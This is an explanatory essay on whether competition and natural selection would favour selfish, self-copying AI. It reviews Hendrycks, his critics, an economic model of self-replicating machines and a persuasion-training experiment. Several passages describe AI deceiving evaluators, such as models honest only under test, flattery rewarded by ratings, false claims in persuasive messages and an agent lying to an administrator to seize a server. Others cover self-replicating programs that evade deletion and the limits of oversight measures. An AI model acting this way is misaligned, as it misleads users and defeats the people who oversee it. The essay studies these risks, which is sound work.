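His examples are very broad. They include an AI system that takes over a task and puts someone out of work, one so charming that its users would protest if its owner shut it down, and one that helps researchers build systems that are harder to understand. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at humans' expense.

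A translation program is selfish under this broad definition if people copy it because it translates well and some translators lose work as a result. The definition makes it easy to show that competition favours selfish AI, because many successful products leave somebody worse off. But this gives us little reason to expect the program to resist its owners. The frightening conclusion follows only if "selfish" has its ordinary meaning, which describes a system that protects itself and gathers power whatever its owners want. Competition might favour that kind of selfishness too, but a program's popularity is not evidence that it does.

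### Are AI systems more like wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. Dogs meet the conditions just as wolves do, yet breeders have made most dogs friendlier. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's definition of natural selection includes dog breeding, but his conclusion holds only when nobody is choosing which variants spread.

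Hendrycks defended his broad definition by quoting Godfrey-Smith's remark that the line between natural and artificial selection is unimportant in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but it strongly affects which traits evolve, and Hendrycks is predicting traits.

They use another of Godfrey-Smith's ideas to explain the difference. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he describes processes ranging from "paradigm" cases of evolution by natural selection to "marginal" ones. Cailin O'Connor explains in her 2015 review that he places populations in a space with several dimensions, so a population can be more or less Darwinian. Populations nearest the paradigm cases can evolve new and useful structures. Computer viruses are a marginal case because the most infectious ones spread, but most viruses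 never mutate. Empires are also marginal because they grow at one another's expense but don't have offspring in any clear sense.

The table applies some of these dimensions to AI models, using Boudry and Friederich's comparison and the evidence from Hugging Face.

| Dimension | Typical animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional random errors | Almost perfect; developers make most changes on purpose |
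| Source of inherited traits | Parents | Parent models, but also data and methods from unrelated ones |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small adjustments or complete redesigns |
| Reasons for success | Largely the animal's own traits | The model's traits, but also its developer's reputation and documentation |
| Selection | Usually blind | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. If developers reject models that deceive people or seek power, those traits reduce a model's fitness, just as biting reduces a dog's fitness.

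A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders select dogs for aggression, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, Boudry argues that even an army would not want a weapon that turned on its makers. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they escaped human control and competed to copy themselves. Boudry discusses this possibility again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

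They then consider whether market competition could undo domestication. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines, regulators set standards, and one disaster can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although its early critics expected competition to make it less safe. In both industries, people rewarded safety or required it by law.

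These examples show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. They are less helpful for predicting its effect on AI, because a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers. A misleading answer from an AI may go unnoticed, and a false political advertisement can harm people who never saw it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has too many uses for regulators to list every way it might fail, as they can for a reactor, and that even its developers don't fully understand how it works.

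Hendrycks had also anticipated the comparison with breeding, and argues that developers have less choice than they seem to because they must select whatever keeps them competitive. A dog breeder who prefers gentle dogs can keep breeding them even if fierce ones sell better, but a company that prefers cautious AI may lose its customers to a less cautious rival, as Butler's mill owner would if he kept his slow looms. If so, the company's preferences matter less than those of its customers and regulators. This weakens the claim that developers' foresight will keep AI safe, but it doesn't show that customers will prefer selfish systems.

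### What does training select?

Eric Drexler, who proposed software markets with Mark Miller in the 1980s, argues that Hendrycks's comparison with organisms fails at an earlier stage. In his essay *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), he distinguishes between selecting whole organisms and selecting the parts and methods that go into an AI system.

An animal has to survive before it can reproduce. All its abilities evolved under that condition, so self-preservation underlies them. In AI training, by contrast, the developer gives the model a task, measures its error, adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process from the adjusted weights. Nothing in this procedure rewards a version for lasting longer. Even a version that performs badly contributes to the next one, because its errors show which way to change the weights, whereas an animal that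 dies before reproducing contributes nothing to the next generation.

Developers also select designs, training methods and datasets. They keep a method if it produces good models, and other teams can adopt it immediately. Many products now combine several models, each of which runs only while it has a task to do. Drexler concludes that a survival instinct doesn't arise by default, because no individual system has had to survive.

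Drexler accepts that AI systems can learn selfish behaviour in other ways. Language models train on text by people who fear death and want power, so a model can imitate those motives when a situation calls for them. A developer might also train a system in an environment where protecting itself helps it complete its task. He thinks developers can correct these tendencies more easily than they could correct a drive that shaped every ability the system had.

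This is a good reason not to expect a newly trained model to behave like an animal, but it is less reassuring about what happens after training, when companies compare finished models and decide which to sell, keep and build on. Those decisions select whole systems, or at least whole sets of weights. Drexler recognises this and compares it to breeding domestic animals for usefulness and appeal. He worries mainly that AI systems will become very good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media feeds already do by maximising the time people spend on them.

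### What a breeder can't see

Both replies to Hendrycks depend on people selecting the traits they want. But people often reward traits they would reject if they thought about it. A customer who wants good advice may still freely give better ratings to an AI adviser that praises every business plan than to one that points out the flaws. If the developer trains on those ratings, the next adviser will flatter more.

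Hendrycks explains why this could get worse as AI systems learn more than the people who rate them. Developers may intend to reward true answers, but they can only reward answers that the raters believe. They therefore reward the system for agreeing with the raters even when the raters are wrong.

A breeder also sees only what an animal does and how it looks. Darwin noted this limit in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Developers can examine a model's internal workings to some extent, but they rely heavily on its behaviour in tests. An honest model and one that behaves honestly only during tests may get the same score.

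Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of a model. Of these, 900 are honest, 80 deceive people even during tests, and 20 deceive people only when they detect no test. The developer discards the 80 that fail, leaving 920. The proportion of deceptive versions falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But the test can't detect the remaining 20, so repeating it won't remove them.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a model that hides its motives to avoid rejection must already have motives worth hiding, so the argument assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to produce. They add that the deception would be a Darwinian process only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that.

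They are right that the test in the example did not create the 20 hidden deceivers, but selection never creates the variants it acts on. The first deceivers could come from imitation of human motives, as Drexler suggests, or from a mistake in training, and they would then pass tests that examine only behaviour. Whether they become more common is a separate question, which depends on whether hidden deception leads customers or developers to copy them more.

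Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. Some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but breeders could learn from such accidents because people discovered the poison when they ate the potatoes. Breeders would have learned much less if the potatoes had been poisonous only when nobody was checking.

### A model of machines that make machines

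In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model. Cowen wanted a model that included two simple ideas. The first is that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least initially, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can make contracts that reward an AI system for good work, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in systems that don't deliver.

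In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes built a model that answers part of this request, though they cite Hendrycks and not Cowen. They wanted to know whether ordinary market prices could keep self-copying machines under control.

The model makes these assumptions:

- Machines and electricity produce output, which can take the form of new machines or goods for people. The supply of electricity is fixed.
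- A machine lasts for one round of production, so the economy must keep replacing its machines.
- Each machine's software contains a number, h. The machine makes h new machines before it makes anything for people, and it installs an exact copy of its software on each.
- Firms buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them. They can switch a machine off but can't change its software.
- Occasionally an error produces a few machines with a different value of h.

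Adding machines can raise an economy's output while reducing what people consume. Suppose total output is 4HE/(H + E), where H is the number of machines and E is the amount of electricity, and there are 100 units of electricity. With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of it goes into replacing machines, and people consume the other 100, which is the most they can have. With 300 machines, output rises to 300, but all of it goes into replacing machines, leaving nothing for people.

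In the good state, each machine has h = 1 and uses one unit of electricity to make one new machine and one unit of goods. If machines, electricity and goods all cost $1 a unit, the owner spends $2 and earns $2. If an error creates a few machines with h = 1.1, each of these makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of goods with the same electricity.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for the greedy machines. An owner who runs one then earns only $0.90 from its goods and spends $1 on electricity, so the owner does better to leave it off. The machine makes no copies, and its type disappears. Ely and Szentes prove that a market with perfect information can protect the good state in this way. The market also needs the right prices, because if buyers paid the same for every machine despite knowing the difference, the greedy ones would still spread.

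If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, the only stable state is one in which people get nothing. A greedy machine's copies sell for $1 each, so its owner earns $0.90 from goods and $1.10 from machines, the same $2 as everyone else, and has no reason to switch it off. Its type grows by 10 per cent a generation, while the ordinary type only replaces itself. If the greedy type starts as one machine in a thousand and conditions don't change, it will make up half the population after about 72 generations.

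Ely and Szentes's most surprising result concerns buyers who know almost everything. Suppose they get a reading of how many new machines each machine made, which can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. An ordinary machine's reading is then always between 0.9 and 1.1, so a reading above 1.1 exposes a greedy one. Suppose also that the probability of an error falls in a straight line as the error gets larger, reaching zero at 0.1. The table assumes that buyers destroy all the copies made by an exposed machine.

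| h | Chance of exposure | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

Slightly greedy machines spread, even though very greedy ones die out. When h is close to 1, halving the extra copies halves the advantage but cuts the chance of exposure to a quarter, so some small amount of greed always gives a machine a net advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds for any imperfect readings, however accurate, and that the only stable state is again the one with no goods for people.

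The proof requires the chance of an error to fall smoothly to zero at the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with h = 1.01 would have a 5 per cent chance of exposure and leave only about 0.96 surviving copies. A precise check with a sharp limit could then keep out small amounts of greed as well as large ones.

The machines also decide how many copies to make, and nobody can edit the copies. Today, the company that trains an AI system decides how many copies to make and whether to edit them. The model is therefore most relevant to a future in which AI systems build or train their successors and people check only the results. It includes no regulators and no incentives that could change a machine's behaviour, so it leaves out the contracts that Cowen wanted. Ely and Szentes show which states can withstand a small invasion, but they don't calculate how an economy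 would get from the good state to the bad one. People would presumably notice their consumption falling long before it reached zero.

Within these limits, the model gives a clearer reason for concern than Hendrycks's general claim about selfishness. The machines do harm without deceiving anyone or competing with people for jobs, because buyers can't tell exactly how much of the machines' output goes into making more of them.

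### What do customers reward?

Cowen says people will copy the AI systems that please them, which leaves open what pleases them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and checked whether the models became less honest.

Batu El and James Zou used two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or posts about real news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose which of two messages they preferred. El and Zou instructed the competing models to stay truthful.

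El and Zou tried two training methods. The first trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the results for false claims and other problems. The table gives the text-feedback results. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of its contests against the original.

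| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78. El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across all the checks and both training methods, problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

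Real people also favoured Llama's sales pitches after training with text feedback over its original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, close to the result with the simulated audience. This confirms that the model had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people preferred the false claims.

The false claims can explain little of Llama's success in sales. They appeared in only about three more pitches per thousand, while the model won about 59 more contests per thousand. Even if every additional false claim had won a contest that the model would otherwise have lost, most of the gain would have come from something else. The dishonesty may have mostly accompanied the gain without causing it. If so, a developer might be able to remove much of it without losing many sales.

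The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, education and income instead of with biographies, problems increased in 13 of 20 comparisons. False sales claims increased for both models under both training methods, but false election claims did not increase on average. Some of the changes were smaller than the variation between repeated checks. Neither audience could look up the facts, whereas a real customer might read reviews or return a product that didn't match its description.

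El and Zou trained their models, which didn't compete to have descendants. But the experiment shows how customers' choices can shape a trait that customers never asked for. This supports Drexler's worry about people-pleasing systems more than the prediction that AI will seek power. The experiment also includes an example of domestication. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's system rejected the job, though they found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

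Customers can also affect how long a company keeps a model. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

The protest fits Hendrycks's prediction that people will try to preserve AI systems they are fond of. Users' attachment was enough to keep GPT-4o in service for about six more months, even if the model had no desire to survive. But OpenAI still controlled the weights, and it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

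## When would people lose control over which machines are copied?

A developer can lose control over copying by publishing a model's weights, even if the model does nothing to escape. Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 can keep running, altering and sharing it, so Meta can't retire it the way OpenAI could retire GPT-4o, whose weights had never been published.

*Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, warned of a more complete loss of control, in which no person would decide which AI systems multiply. Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, biologists in Budapest, wrote it with Luc Steels, the AI researcher whose robots pushed boxes to get their electricity.

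### Breeders and ecosystems

The three researchers call AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules or the conditions in which it runs can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn in the paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, that selfish replication in an ecosystem "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems.

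Their main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, where nobody set a goal and parasites evolved anyway. But Ray could have switched Tierra off whenever he liked. Who decides what spreads and who can stop the copying are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Someone can stop the copying | Nobody can stop all of it |
|---|---|---|
| People choose what spreads | Dog breeding, the Darwin Gödel Machine | Models with published weights |
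| The environment decides what spreads | Tierra | Antibiotic-resistant bacteria |

The three researchers fear that AI will end up where the bacteria are.

Tierra doesn't quite justify the word "reliably", because its programs could run one another's code without giving anything in return, which made theft easy. In Baum's Hayek economy, agents had to buy what they used, and the successful ones mostly did useful work. So what evolves depends on what the rules allow. But nobody can enforce Hayek's rules on every computer connected to the internet, so Tierra is probably the better guide to how escaped agents would evolve.

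### Why might breeders lose control?

Farmers can select cows for milk for centuries without making them any better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people stay in charge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that breeding has made animals easier to control, whereas selection for intelligence should make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

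Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability. These programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't bring a desire to escape. But a chess program's skill is useless outside chess. An agent that can rent servers, install software and fix what breaks already has many of the skills it would need to keep copies of itself running, even if nothing yet leads it to use them that way.

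A replicator doesn't need much intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus has none, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of evolving robots, argues that robots with only an animal's intelligence could do serious harm, especially if they worked together as ants do.

The three researchers also argue that breeders of AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, because its inner workings will be too complex to understand. Behavioural tests often miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. The developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure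 at least once, and only if the tests resembled customers' tasks.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is a risk but replies, as he and Friederich had before, that breeders long managed without understanding genes. But breeders could miss a fault without much harm because a rare bad temper affected only one dog, whereas a fault in a model's weights is in every copy from the first day.

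### What happens when limits on copying leak?

The researchers' most distinctly evolutionary argument is that a limit on copying favours whatever evades it. Antibiotics, for example, kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In a passage Boudry quotes, the three researchers predict that any attempt to control evolvable AI will have the same effect "unless 100% efficient".

Suppose 10,000 ordinary self-copying programs are loose on a network, along with 10 that are better at hiding. Left alone, both types would triple every week. If defenders delete 90 per cent of the ordinary programs each week but only 50 per cent of the evasive ones, the number of ordinary programs falls by 70 per cent a week, while the number of evasive ones grows by 50 per cent.

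| Week | Ordinary | Evasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 |
| 2 | 900 | 23 | 923 |
| 4 | 81 | 51 | 132 |
| 6 | 7 | 114 | 121 |
| 8 | 1 | 256 | 257 |
| 10 | 0 | 577 | 577 |

The defenders would seem to be winning for five weeks, but by week 18 there would be more programs than at the start, and nearly all of them would be evasive.

But the defenders don't need to catch every program. If they deleted 70 per cent of the evasive programs each week, the survivors would triple to only 0.9 times the previous number, and both types would die out. As with self-funding agents, a population shrinks if each program leaves fewer than one successor on average, so the defenders in this example have to delete more than two-thirds of even the most evasive type. Health workers similarly eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone on Earth. The programs that escape deletion are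 still dangerous, because the longer a population takes to die out, the more chances it has to produce a variant that the defenders can't catch.

This kind of selection also requires heritable differences between copies. If the copies are all identical, or if some are harder to find only because of the computers they're on, deleting the ones people find won't make the next generation more evasive.

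### Is a crowd of breeders an ecosystem?

When a model's weights are published, many different parties select which versions to copy. A developer may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. The three researchers think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding.

Boudry answers that this resembles most of the history of husbandry. Thousands of farmers, each choosing for their own reasons, produced medieval crops with no central plan. Their tastes differed, and Boudry thinks such differences make it less likely that all AI systems will turn out alike, for instance selfish and eager for power. A model that someone breeds to be addictive may do harm, as cigarettes do, but Boudry blames the people who wanted an addictive product, not blind evolution.

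This is right about where the harm comes from, but it doesn't restore control, because a breeder who stops using a model can't make the others stop. Diverse tastes may not keep every trait diverse either. Dog owners wanted dogs for hunting, herding and company, but every line had to breed successfully to continue. Similarly, users who want different things from a model all need one that is easy to copy and run, so selection could favour that trait across the population.

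Domesticated organisms can also leave their breeders altogether. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants go feral, concludes that domestication isn't always one-way, though it often leaves organisms less able to survive without people. An AI system that stops when its task is done and waits for instructions would, at first, also be less able to survive without people.

### How near is the danger?

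Boudry summarized his objections in a July 2026 commentary in PNAS. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks the three researchers overstate how close it is. They had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, as edging towards an ecosystem, partly because it gets better at improving itself. Boudry points out that people wrote the coding tests that decide which versions become parents, and that none of its agents reproduce outside the experiment. He is right about who is in control, because people can still decide which changes to keep even when a system becomes very good at changing itself.

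Despite its warnings, the April paper named two thresholds that AI had yet to cross, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. AI systems still rely on people to maintain them, and developers' rules on deployment still limit open-ended evolution. The researchers nevertheless suggested that AI could become a new "major transition", Szathmáry's term for events such as the move from single cells to many-celled bodies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) questions this because the trends the researchers cite, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution.

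AI systems have copied themselves in tests that were simpler than real conditions (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). The two Anthropic researchers also wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Qazinform, *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*).

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite earlier tests of this kind as a reason to think the danger is close. They acknowledge that the ability to copy didn't evolve, but say it makes an ecosystem possible. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a biologist's essay from 2022, is stricter. It says computers could evolve to succeed humans only if they copied themselves completely without human help and kept getting better at it. The tests are relevant to the first requirement. To meet the second, the copies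 would also have to satisfy Lewontin's conditions.

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where doctors first identified Covid-19. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that people already knew all the conceivable routes by which animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

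Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed all the routes, since many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. This weakens the analogy, but it also weakens his own position somewhat, because if nobody can list the routes in advance, it is less reassuring that no known system has taken one. Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He mainly disagrees about how soon that will happen and how bad it would be.

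### Did computer viruses evolve?

Boudry judges how bad losing control would be by looking at computer viruses, which he calls the closest thing to feral AI. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it and update their protection, which they do long before it has infected every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe.

Computer viruses and worms show that people can lose control of copying. A worm is a program that copies itself onto other computers without anyone's help. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that spread much faster than he had intended. It usually checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and the extra copies overwhelmed thousands of machines. By the time Morris wanted to stop the worm, he couldn't. It did not evolve, however, because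 all the copies ran the same program.

Some later viruses do change their own code to evade antivirus software. Usually this only disguises the program, for example by scrambling each copy with a different key, so that the copies look different but do the same thing. New ways of spreading or doing damage have normally come from programmers who rewrote an old virus or borrowed part of it. Boudry gives no example of a virus that gained a new ability without a programmer's help.

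Families of computer viruses therefore evolve in much the same way as commercial software. New versions inherit code from old ones, and antivirus companies eliminate some versions faster than others, but people design most of the changes, so viruses are a poor test of what software would do if it evolved without people directing it. Decades without catastrophe show that defenders can cope with programs that copy themselves but depend on people to improve them.

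Random changes break most ordinary programs, but simpler code can tolerate them better. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, filled a closed system with random 32-byte programs, none written to copy itself. Self-copying programs arose through mutation and through programs acting on one another. Richards also made programs that solved a mathematical problem more likely to interact with others, and the ability to solve it evolved alongside the ability to copy. This pressure led to compact, robust copying code sooner, because the copying code had to leave room for code that solved the problem. These programs were tiny and ran in an environment built for them, so, like viruses, they are not a forecast of wild AI.

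A language model could make the virus independent of its programmer. It can write changes that are likely to work, as in Economy of Minds, and the virus's copies could inherit them. Defenders can now often identify millions of copies of a virus from one description. They would lose some of this advantage if each copy could devise its own changes. But defenders would have language models too, and Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

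Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that viruses often become less deadly. A parasite that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of places to live, so the comparison is reassuring only while feral programs need people to keep the electricity on. The comparison also doesn't cover harm to bystanders. The Brighter Side of News describes the April paper's example of cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. They didn't depend on the organisms they poisoned, so their evolution didn't limit the harm.

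### Does deception need a stake in survival?

The three researchers had argued that AI systems already show an ability to deceive, which makes it harder for breeders to tell which ones are safe. Boudry replies that these systems only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, but moths with better false eyes leave more offspring, so the deception helps spread their genes. A language model that writes a lie is continuing a text based on patterns in its training data. Boudry writes that once a company has put the model into service, whether anyone believes the lie has no effect on the model's future copies.

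Müller and colleagues argue that the deception gives AI systems leverage over people wherever it came from, and they don't claim that it evolved. They argue that a system could use this leverage to gain other abilities, including the ability to make copies that vary. Suppose an agent tells an administrator that a busy server is idle, and the administrator gives it control of the server. The agent then controls the server even if it had no reason of its own to deceive the administrator.

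Boudry's distinction still matters. One agent may deceive an administrator by accident, but later agents won't get steadily better at deception unless it affects which agents are copied. Boudry's two essays are in tension on whether it does. In the earlier one, he argues that deception lowers a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that deceive and select against the trait. In that case, future copies do depend on how a model deceives, because lies that the laboratory misses may not count against the model.

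### What does precaution require?

Müller and colleagues base their case for acting now on the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, a statement on the environment that governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that when society could collapse, people must plan for the worst outcome that any expert thinks possible.

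Boudry objects that people who apply the precautionary principle count the dangers of a technology but ignore the harm of doing without it. He blames the principle for thousands of deaths from coal and other fossil fuels that nuclear power could have prevented, and for delays to the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although Covid-19 caused many more clots. He still allows for a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks.

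The declaration calls only for cost-effective measures, which leaves room for Boudry's complaint. Few people have a good reason to release an agent that copies itself without permission, so a ban would place little burden on most developers, and both sides support one. Requiring somebody to review every fine-tune before publication would be a far greater burden, since Hugging Face alone hosts millions of models.

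### What would a limit on copying have to detect?

The April paper proposes intervening in each part of the evolutionary process. People would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. They would treat adapters and merged models as genetic material, reviewing each one and recording where it came from. Regular tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. According to the HUN-REN statement, human control of AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete.

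Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't enforce such proposals until they know which systems are evolvable. They suggest checking each system for these properties:

- It can start copies of itself or new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something alters what it passes on, such as fine-tuning, merging or rewriting its own code.
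- Some versions do better than others, whether by earning more, scoring higher or evading control.
- It can act on the world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Ordinary products already have most of these properties. A coding assistant may save notes for later sessions, rewrite its tools, compete for customers and use a browser. Rana and Singh therefore ask whether the properties together form a working evolutionary loop. Many current products lack one part of that loop, the ability to start copies of themselves without a person.

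The proposed thresholds for release include bans on agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and a requirement that developers be able to revoke any variant. These rules are clear but not numerical. A regulator who wanted a number could count the copies each agent starts without approval before it stops running, and measure how closely those copies resemble it in the traits that helped it spread. If agents averaged more than one such copy each, and the copies closely resembled them in those traits, the population could both grow and evolve.

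Each measure depends on somebody detecting something:

| Measure | What someone must detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval for copying | A copy that an agent started | Copies on computers outside the scheme |
| Records of ancestry | Which models a variant came from | Unlabelled parents, traits passed on by distillation |
| Tests for deception | Behaviour that changes when nobody is checking | A model that recognises the test |
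| Signed variants that developers can revoke | An unsigned or revoked copy still running | Computers that don't check signatures |
| Tests of shutdown | An agent that keeps running after an order to stop | Copies that nobody knows about |

Records of ancestry would have large gaps at first, since most models on Hugging Face have no parent listed. Regulators could check the ancestry of some of these models by comparing weights, as Li and colleagues did, but only if they had the weights.

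A sandbox, a closed system from which programs can't reach the outside world, avoids many of these problems while an experiment is running. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) asks whether a sandbox is enough, because a system that had evolved to deceive might seem safe until someone let it out. Even if the sandbox detects every attempt to leave, the people who approve the release still have to determine whether the system would behave differently outside.

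If a program did get out, defenders could still reduce the number of copies it makes. Zhou and Freeman recommend securing connected devices better, watching for unusual network traffic and isolating infected machines. These measures don't have to work every time, as long as together they keep each program to fewer than one successor on average. To know whether they had succeeded, defenders would have to estimate how many copies they had missed, because a falling count could mean either that the programs were dying out or that the ones still running had become harder to find.

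## Is needing money the same as needing to stay alive?

Programs that copied themselves could escape all human control and evolve for years without being much like animals. They could meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as rabbits do, because those conditions concern how the members of a population vary, inherit and multiply. But a rabbit that can't find grass is hungry, while a program that can't find customers is short of money. Whether these are the same kind of trouble depends on what the rabbit does with the grass.

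### What food is for

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it was a mistake to compare food with fuel. Food becomes part of the animal that eats it, whereas petrol never becomes part of the engine that burns it. An animal's cells constantly break down and replace their own proteins, so it keeps its form only by exchanging its matter. Unlike a parked car, it can't go on existing without doing anything. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas argued that this is why organisms have needs at all.

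In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. A system is autopoietic if its processes make the parts that keep those processes going. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars and not car factories. Maturana and Varela treated reproduction as secondary, since a living thing has to exist before it can reproduce. A mule, for example, almost never has offspring, but it rebuilds its body all its life.

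The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo emphasised that every process in an organism is precarious, meaning that it would run down if the others stopped supporting it. He also pointed out that the theory, in which a system either keeps producing itself or falls apart, doesn't explain why an animal looks for food while it still has reserves. In 2005 he argued that an organism must also detect that it is drifting towards its limits and act in time, as the rabbit does when hunger makes it look for food.

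Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, used these ideas to argue that AI systems are not agents in the biological sense. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold properly only because the cell keeps its interior chemistry within narrow limits, using a membrane and pumps built from proteins and fats. If any part of this fails, the rest soon fails too. For Jaeger, an organism's first goal is to keep making itself, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from the people who supply its instructions, data and computer.

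Jaeger adds that engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines. A cell has no such separation, because its genes carry the instructions for the enzymes that read the genes. He accepts that programs can simulate self-production, but says that none of the AI methods in use when he wrote was based on it. He also doubts that a simulation would have all the powers of a living thing, and concludes that true general intelligence is extremely unlikely in algorithms. That conclusion depends on the further premise that general intelligence requires goals of one's own, but a system could become extremely good at solving problems people set for it without needing anything itself.

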